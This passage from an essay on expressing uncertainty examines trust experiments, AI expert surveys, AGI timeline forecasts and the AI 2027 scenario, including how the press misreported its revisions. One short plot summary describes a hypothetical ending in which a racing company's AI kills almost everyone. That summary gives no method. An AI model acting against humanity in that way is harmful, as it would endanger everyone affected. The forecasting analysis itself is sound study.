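A range made readers slightly less sure of the figure, as it should, and hardly changed their opinion of the people who produced it. A verbal hedge reduced trust in the figure nearly four times as much, and also somewhat reduced trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to keep people from seeing an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

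Small differences in format affected readers' trust. The third experiment used a news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The range didn't detectably lower trust in the figure when it appeared beside the central estimate, even though the top of the range is more than twelve times the bottom. Trust fell when the range appeared without the central estimate, or when the story gave the uncertainty as "±99,000". The word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers didn't register it as a sign of uncertainty.

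The fourth experiment used migration figures, which are more contentious. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less from the start, but reacted to stated uncertainty much as everyone else did.

The researchers then ran a field experiment on the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, readers of a live article about a rise in unemployment saw the new rate given in one of three ways: as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who had seen the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who had seen the plain version, an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist didn't measurably change. These readers had chosen to take part, though, and on average rated the statisticians above five out of seven for trustworthiness,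 so the result may not hold for a hostile audience.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a hedge without numbers lowered it by 0.26. Only the hedge reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

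A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, comes closer to forecasting. Some participants read how many people had died per day in the past week, and others read a projection for the coming week of 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range didn't significantly lower trust in the number or the source, whether the figure was current or projected. The hedge again lowered trust in the number, but this time not in the source.

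In one less reassuring study, described by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single figure. The researchers who ran it concluded that ranges "may be more intellectually honest" but erode public confidence. Some work on earthquake and climate projections has found that stating uncertainty increases trust, but Kerr and colleagues found no increase in their own two studies. Overall, the evidence suggests that stating uncertainty in numbers usually does little harm to trust in a source, but it gives no good reason to expect trust to increase.

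### Two arguments against candour

Some people object that hedges help opponents and give everyone else a reason to wait. The tobacco industry used uncertainty about the health effects of smoking this way, as the journalist Laura Helmuth recalled in the National Academy of Sciences proceedings. Critics of the IPCC have done the same, according to Budescu and colleagues.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about waiting. In one study that Dhami and Mandel describe, nearly half of the participants who received a best estimate with a range around it waited for more information, even though waiting was costly and the information lost value over time. In another, national security officials who saw exact probabilities became more willing to gather information but did not make riskier decisions, and in that case gathering information was sensible. Whether delay is a mistake depends on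 what is lost by waiting and what people could learn in the meantime. A writer can state both. For example, a minister who reads that the next useful test is a year away has less reason to wait for it.

The worry about manufactured doubt is harder to test. Participants in the trust experiments read one text and didn't see an opponent use its stated uncertainty to cast doubt on it. The migration experiment suggests that people don't automatically use a range to reject a figure they dislike. However, van der Bles and colleagues also cite research in which people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced how they read ambiguous ranges. If a forecaster's range for AGI runs from 2027 to after 2050, a sceptic may remember 2050 and a frightened reader 2027. Including a central estimate makes it harder for readers to pick the date that fits what they already believe.

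Leaving out uncertainty also has risks. In the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Manski criticized "incredible certitude" and warned that the public could eventually stop taking official estimates at face value, though he had no experiment to support this. A stronger reason to use numbers is that they are harder to distort than words. An opponent can stretch "there is some uncertainty" to mean almost anything, but has to misquote a forecaster to turn a 90% chance into an even one.

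The other argument against candour is that nobody notices it. The evidence for this includes readers ignoring the word "estimated" and leaving tables unopened. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, doubling or halving the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the unemployment figure seemed. In Kerr and colleagues' UK study, adding a range didn't make the number seem more uncertain. The Illinois volunteers did respond to width. Those who saw a narrow range for "very likely" gave ranges about half as wide as the ones given by those who saw the IPCC's full range. But they had been asked to interpret the term, and ordinary readers may pass over a bracketed range without thinking about it.

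Hedges can also disappear before readers see them. Helmuth said journalists have so much to explain that they are tempted to omit uncertainty. Journalists who reported Amodei's remarks at Davos left out his "I don't know". This is a reason to choose hedges that are hard to remove. An editor can cut "might" without changing the rest of the sentence, but has to rewrite the claim to remove "a 30% chance".

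### How far the findings carry over to AI

None of these experiments used statements about AI. The findings on interpretation probably carry over best, because "likely" is as vague in a report on AI as in one on climate. The exact readings may differ, since they also depend on how severe or memorable the outcome is. They may also depend on how precisely the event is defined. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot nights than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The two sentences differed in other ways, but the same problem could affect how readers interpret a claim that "transformative AI" is likely if the writer doesn't define the term.

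The findings on trust apply most directly to test results. A statement that a model solves 60% of a set of tasks, with a range of 50% to 70%, has much the same form as an unemployment estimate. A forecast that an AI system has a 30% chance of passing the software engineering trial by the end of 2028 is a different kind of statement. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, welcomes van der Bles and colleagues' results in its *Paper Summary* but points out that they didn't test probabilities attached to beliefs. Projected deaths for the coming week are closer to such a forecast, but they came from epidemiological models of an outbreak already under way.

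The UK experiments also mostly concerned figures from civil servants and statisticians, who, unlike AI companies, don't sell what they measure. Readers may suspect a company of marketing when it says its model might be dangerous, and of evasion when it says the evidence is unclear. Giving a range might reduce this suspicion or have no effect on it, and we can't tell which from experiments with official statistics.

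These researchers also did not ask whether hearing that advanced AI may come soon makes people more worried or changes their minds about policy. Someone can trust a forecast completely and still oppose regulation, or distrust it and support regulation as a precaution. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to read the same AI forecast as a flat prediction, a "might" or a 30% chance, then ask what probability they understood, how concerned they were and whether they would support a particular law.

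Many people now read reports through summaries written by language models, which can change the meaning. Dhami and Mandel list as an open question whether the degree of uncertainty changes as a message passes through the media or social networks. A language model could replace "a 60–70% chance" with "likely", leaving readers without the numbers, or convert "likely" into a percentage using a scale that may differ from the report's. Authors can check for this before publishing by asking several models to summarise the text and give the probability of its main claim.

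### Choosing the wording

For a forecast of a defined event, the evidence best supports putting a number in the sentence. Writers whose employers require a standard term can add it after the number, as in "There is a 30% chance (unlikely) that an AI system will pass the trial by the end of 2028." Defining the term in an appendix can help people compare reports, but it doesn't replace the number in the sentence.

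Writers should report a test result as a central estimate with a range. "The model solved 60% of the tasks (range 50% to 70%)" is better than "about 60%", which readers are likely to take as exact, or "60%, though there is some uncertainty", which may make them doubt the figure more than they should. Readers are poor at judging how wide a range is without context, so writers should also explain what the range covers and whether a value at either end would change the decision.

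Choosing a format is harder when the forecaster doesn't have a single probability. A range such as 10–40% is honest, but some readers will fix on one end and others will put off acting. Adding a best estimate, say 25%, reduces the tendency to fix on one end, provided the forecaster actually holds that estimate. When several experts disagree, readers are less tempted to simply count how many agree if each expert gives a number than if they all say "likely".

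Numerical probabilities matter most when a danger is severe but improbable. Readers overestimate the lowest terms on the official scales more than any others, and "unlikely" may also turn their attention away from the danger. Writing "a 2% chance" avoids the overestimate, and Kent's advice to write a few more words helps keep readers' attention on the danger.

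## Stating when an AI milestone will arrive

A forecaster who writes "a 30% chance by the end of 2028" has put a number in the sentence, but readers still have to guess what the number covers. A complete timeline forecast takes five steps:

1. Define the milestone and its resolution criterion.
2. State the assumptions.
3. Give at least three points of the probability distribution, such as the dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that the milestone never arrives.
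4. Say whether the numbers are a model's output or an overall judgement.
5. Date the forecast.

The definition has to come first because every later number changes with it.

### What counts as arrival

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

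The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence") by 2042. They gave a 50% chance that it will be possible to automate every occupation by 2098.

The definitions make this 56-year gap hard to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can beat people at every task, they should also be able to take over every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues present the gap in the 2023 round as an effect of framing. Slow adoption shouldn't account for it, because the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire counts an occupation as automatable once suitable machines "could be built", whether or not anyone buys them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions barely changed in the next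 round. Perhaps respondents reacted to the phrase "full automation of labor" and pictured a world in which people no longer work. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute.

The gap has been shrinking. The table combines figures from Portfolio and from Korzekwa and co-authors' journal paper on the 2023 round.

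| Survey round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A writer who quotes only one column gives readers a date that is either within a generation or after everyone now working has retired. PYMNTS used the early date in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Even specialists can misstate the definition. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar than doing every task.

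The survey's most quoted result has a similar problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, in which AI Impacts asked for the probability of future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. A minority of very high answers pulled the 2024 mean up to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

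This wording joins two outcomes and sets no deadline. Someone who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9% would answer 10%, and so would someone who gives extinction the full 10%. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported the 2023 median as "a 5 percent chance" of human extinction, leaving out disempowerment. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, handled the 2024 figures better by keeping both outcomes and giving the mean as well as the median.

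Critics have also attacked the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the extinction question, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* says people underrate the survey because of misunderstandings and because AI Impacts described its method only briefly. A 10% response rate would distort the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, which is some reassurance, but the more worried people within each group may still have replied more often. The 2024 sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

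### Who decides that it has happened

A resolution criterion can be a test or a vote. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a vote for its AGI question. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, and AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of them agree that it exists. Under the definition they are to apply, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

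A footnote to the same article defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed nine in ten lawyers but not the best ones could meet only the first definition, while one that beat the best lawyers but cost ten times as much could meet only the second.

Voting avoids the need to design a test today for a system nobody has seen, but it means that panellists are forecasting how a panel will vote. This is easy to forget. In an earlier wave of the survey, the institute asked what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average expert answered 23%. The institute's report first gave this as the probability of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it as "only a 23% chance". The institute restored the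 original meaning after criticism, according to an update on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, and that they would be wrong, would also answer 23%, despite giving rapid progress no chance.

Metaculus has more than one question about general AI, and it uses lists of tests to define the milestone. Its question on a "weakly general" system covers conversation, language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and a video game. Its question on the first "general AI system" includes harder written tests and requires the system to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay this milestone even if AI has already transformed office work. Someone who cites "the Metaculus date for AGI" should say which question they mean.

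### Assumptions and conditional dates

The institute asked the panel its AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as judged by the panel, would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

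The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must be 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median at about 2057 or 2058. Someone who reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" gives a date seven or eight years earlier than that median and leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

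These results are approximate because medians of individual answers don't multiply exactly. Consider three invented experts:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Chloe | 30% | 80% | 24% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 24%. The results differ because Ana is nearly sure AGI will arrive but expects it late, while Chloe doubts it will arrive but expects it soon if it does. If the experts most confident of AGI also expected it earliest, the two methods would give the same result. This may be roughly true of the real panel, in which case 40% is a fair estimate. The institute could check by multiplying each panellist's own answers and publishing the median of the results.

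AI Impacts uses another kind of condition, about the state of the world. Its dates assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption" (the wording from the 2022 round). A world war would presumably count as a disruption, but it is less clear whether a deliberate slowdown would. SMARTmania reports that Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. If companies did slow down and high-level machine intelligence arrived late, defenders and critics of the survey could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition had not been met. A forecaster can avoid this argument by naming the events the forecast excludes and giving them a probability or, better still, by including those events in the forecast.

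### Why one date is too few

Readers who see only the 50% dates from the 2023 survey miss how much closer its forecasts were at the 10% level. Korzekwa and co-authors reported a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2037. These dates are ten years apart, while the 50% dates are 69 years apart. A government worried about being caught unprepared would care mostly about the early dates.

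The Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers also imply about a 20% chance that the milestone will arrive by 2039, within the working life of most of a minister's staff. A minister who hears only "2050" may leave the subject to a successor.

Public figures often give a range of dates with no probabilities. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, possibly sooner. In October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could take two to three years, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

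His range ran from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035 in December, and from late 2028 to late 2029 ten months later, in October. The near end moved about two years earlier and the far end about six, so he now sounds much more precise.

How much Hassabis changed his mind depends on what his ranges mean. If each one covers the middle 80% of his probability, then in December he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and in October a 90% chance of arriving by late 2029. That would be an enormous change, and if 2029 ended without AGI, it would count heavily against his October forecast. But if he meant only that these were the most likely few years, with a 30% chance between them and most of the rest later, then 2029 could easily pass without AGI and that wouldn't count against his forecast. Readers can't tell from the reported remarks which he meant.

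The Tom's Guide headline, that human-level AI "could arrive by 2028", kept only the early end of the range. The article gives 2028 or 2029. If the range did cover the middle 80%, Hassabis was giving arrival by 2028 about a one-in-ten chance. "Could" makes the headline defensible, but it would be just as defensible if he had given a 1% or 60% chance.

Tom's Guide also reports that Hassabis acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This doesn't show that he also chose his dates for effect, but when he gives an earlier date, readers can't tell whether the evidence changed or he wants governments to hurry. He could separate the forecast from the appeal by saying, "I give it a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and I think 30% is enough to start preparing now." An economist who rejected the advice could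 then still use the number.

Hassabis was more useful in an April interview with Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, where he listed problems that researchers still have to solve before AGI. These include making systems learn continuously from new experience, remember better and reason more reliably. If systems still can't learn continuously at the end of 2027, readers will have reason to doubt the early end of his range before that date passes.

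### Model output or overall judgement

Some timeline forecasts come from a calculation, such as extending a trend in test results until it crosses a threshold. The calculation gives the right probability only if its assumptions are right, and the forecaster may doubt them. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that an AI system will pass the software engineering trial by the end of 2029. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is broadly sound, and would give a pass only a 15% chance if it isn't. Their overall judgement is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 47%. Either figure can be reported honestly, but a forecaster who publishes the 60% without saying that it is a model's output claims more certainty than they have.

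AI Impacts' survey respondents gave probabilities for a few points in time, and none had to name the group's 50% date. Analysts calculate that date from the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they first fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Someone who reports 2042 should therefore call it the survey's combined estimate rather than the typical researcher's answer, which may be different.

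Forecasters can also hold one view based on their own reasoning and another, usually more uncertain, that accounts for other experts' opinions. It helps if they say which one they are publishing. If ten forecasters each move towards the others' views before publishing, readers who treat the ten forecasts as independent will count the same evidence several times.

### The date of the forecast

AI Impacts' estimate of 2042 was already 21 months old when it was published. A newspaper that reported it in September 2026 as what researchers "now" think would have been describing views they held before any of the 2025 or 2026 models came out.

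Even three weeks can change the evidence behind a forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise from 1.5 to 3.1 hours was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year. The median combines answers from April with answers from the survey's last days, when this new evidence was available.

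Individual forecasters change their minds too. Forethought gave Kokotajlo's median as 2030 for AI that matches top experts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him in November as saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". The two milestones are different, but anyone who cites Kokotajlo without a date could be citing either view.

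Dated forecasts also let readers see whether a milestone is getting closer or staying the same distance away. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. In AI Impacts' series, the distance to the 50% date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, which doesn't fit the pattern well. Some of that fall may come from asking different people, since each round draws on recent authors. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, it compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier. Their average expectations had risen, so at least part of the change in that panel's forecasts came from people changing their minds rather than from a change in who answered.

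### How broad should a timeline be?

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that people who have thought hard about the question disagree. In February 2025 Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that either Amodei or Erdil has almost no chance of being right.

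Ord's other reason is that many forecasters already have broad distributions, which a single date conceals. In a set of forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every middle-80% range was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from three years to a hundred. He also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which puts 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later terms. A plan made only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

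Ord argues that summarising a curve like Kokotajlo's as "four years" would leave almost everyone thinking of three to five. A policymaker who understood the curve would say something closer to "you have no idea when it will happen". Ord concedes that this understates how much information the curve contains, but he prefers it to the single number.

But if Kokotajlo and Ord both said only "no idea" or "it's very uncertain", readers would not see that they disagree about something that matters. Kokotajlo gives AI at the level of top experts about an even chance by 2030, while Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance within five years. Their milestones differ, so the comparison is rough, but someone deciding whether to start a six-year research programme would want to know which of them is nearer the truth.

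A wide range can also protect a forecaster from being wrong. Almost nothing that happens in the next decade could disprove a forecast of three to a hundred years. Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" was much riskier, and readers will learn more from it when 2030 comes. When experts disagree and only one side has tested the newest models, the tests should count for more than the number of people on each side, so the best estimate may not be in the middle.

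A broad distribution also doesn't settle where to put effort. Someone can accept Ord's curve and still work mainly on early arrival, because the world would be least prepared then. Ord accepts part of this argument and thinks governments should do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on early dates and neglecting projects that take longer, such as founding a research field.

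A writer should report disagreement among forecasters separately from the uncertainty in one person's forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30% chance. A writer should give both figures, because a combined figure of about 55% would hide the disagreement.

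Ord is right that the range should be broad when the evidence is this thin, and that one date will mislead people. The objections apply to giving the range alone. A forecaster can keep the long tail and still state a probability that the milestone will arrive in the next few years. Most decisions depend on that part of the forecast, and it can be checked first.

### A model statement

This example reuses the invented software engineering trial from earlier. The probabilities up to 2030 are the same as before, and the rest are also invented.

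> This forecast, made on 7 October 2026, is for the first time an AI system completes, during one month at an ordinary software company, nine in ten of the tasks that a newly hired engineer would get, to the standard the company applies to its own staff. Three outside engineers will choose the company and decide by majority whether the system has passed. We give this a 14% chance by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 51% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2045, and an 8% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. These figures allow for wars, new laws and a fall in investment. They depend most on whether spending on AI chips keeps growing at its present rate, which we think is 60% likely. If it does, the chance of a pass by the end of 2028 is 40%, and if it doesn't, 15%. The figures are our overall judgement. Extending the trend in test results gives a 50% chance by the end of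 2028, but we expect ordinary work to be harder than the tests. A trial at a real company, even a failed one, would change our estimate more than another test result. We will publish a new forecast in April 2027.

Most people will see only one sentence of the forecast, so the forecaster should write that sentence too: "There is a 14% chance that an AI system will pass the trial by the end of 2027, and about an even chance by the end of 2030." Each half gives a date and its probability, so a headline writer who uses only one half will still report both.

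## A scenario with a date in its title: the case of AI 2027

Most people who heard of AI 2027 saw only its title. Five people published the forecast in April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In January 2026, several newspapers reported one of these revisions as a retreat from a firm prediction that the five had never made.

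### What the authors believed in April 2025

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story with numerical forecasts in a side panel and technical supplements behind it. Lifland summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI systems improve at programming until, in early 2027, they can do nearly all of it at the leading company, and China steals the company's model. By the end of that year, the systems have improved their successors to the point of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and the AI turns out to be safe. The authors thought the race ending more likely. They wrote the second partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

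They were also less certain about the year than the title suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post, gave 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion and 2027 as the single most likely year. Kokotajlo, the lead author, therefore gave the explosion less than an even chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about one chance in five that events move at least that quickly.

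These caveats were public, but a reader had to look for them. Alexander's was on his own blog, and the graphs comparing several forecasters' distributions were in a supplement.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 two months before publication. Alexander explained that the team kept the title and the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because they would be "annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

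A detailed story needs a date, and the modal year is a fair choice. But a story built from likely steps tends to place events too early. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of occurring each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, even though it has a 60% chance of occurring at least once in 30 months. Some of the surprises left out this way, such as a war or a chip shortage, would slow AI down.

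### Three dates that newspapers confused

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The Guardian covered this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other outlets followed.

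*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, lists the group's mistakes. Most came from confusing the modal year, the median date, and the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. That last date can differ a lot from the median of many runs with inputs drawn at random.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose AGI requires two stages of work, starting in January 2026. The first will take 1, 2 or 9 years and the second 1, 2 or 6 years, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 15 years.

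| Summary | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely total | 3 | January 2029 |
| One run with both stages at their median | 4 | January 2030 |
| Median of all nine totals | 7 | January 2033 |

A journalist who compared last year's most likely date with this year's median would report a four-year delay, though the forecaster had changed nothing.

The AI Futures Project found these errors in the coverage:

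| Error | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's run on median inputs | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
| Presenting a run on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

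The group's own presentation made these errors easier to make. It conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, so a reporter trying to compare median with median or mode with mode would have had trouble finding the numbers. Its website opened with a forecast based on Lifland's inputs. A note in the corner explained this, but Kokotajlo was the author journalists knew. The group later changed the default to his inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027. It also wrote to each publication's contact address. According to the group's comments under a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one publication replied, and it denied any mistake.

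Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed their views, but by less than the headlines implied. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

### Criticism of the model and the name

A computational physicist who writes as titotal had raised a deeper objection in mid-2025, after examining the code of the original timelines model. One version of that model extrapolated METR's time horizon from 15 minutes. In the variant that the forecasters weighted at roughly 40%, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The sum of the doubling times, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 and so on, never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, even if it starts at a nanosecond.

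The modellers used the curve only until it reached the level they required, so the infinity itself did not distort the forecast. The 10% figure was a problem because it largely determined the date, yet they had chosen it by judgement and entered it without any uncertainty. titotal also found that a graph the group had shared did not match the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted several errors, including the graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they defended using judgement where no data exist. A revised model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. It still gave a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027, so they continued to call 2027 a serious possibility. According to the AI Futures Project, corrections to the model were one reason Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July.

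Titotal had the better case on communication. Graphs and code look like measurement to most readers, and Lifland acknowledged that the supplement did not prominently state how much the forecast depended on inputs the forecasters chose. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared that people would dismiss the model. He could have addressed that fear by showing the date with two or three different values in place of the 10%.

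Other critics wanted the scenario renamed because the year in its title no longer matched what the authors thought. Kokotajlo replied that renaming it would take a lot of effort just to repeat what they had said from the start. He preferred to publish more scenarios with other dates, so that no single year would be taken as the group's view.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July raised this to about 75%. Results varied widely between measures. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's $18 billion. METR's time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66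 times the pace of the curve in the faulty graph the group had published.

### From April to August 2026

After January the forecasts moved earlier again. The group now tracked a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. These are the median dates:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
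|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed, and new models had continued the trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

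The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), puts the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's distribution between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's between June 2027 and October 2070. Both distributions assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The update describes the timelines as only slightly shorter, which is reasonable given such wide ranges. A newspaper that saw only the medians could have reported that Kokotajlo had brought his date forward from 2028 to 2027.

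The August update also included a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times as fast. The speed-up beyond normal would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and ends in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, after an adjustment, suggested 3.5 months per doubling, which gives about November 2027. A six-week difference in the estimated doubling time moves the result by half a year, so a date from such a model should always come with the inputs that produced it.

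### "Will be happening in 2027 after all"

On 10 November 2026 the group published its largest revision. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate and guessed that most of the increase came from AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now considered it likely that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

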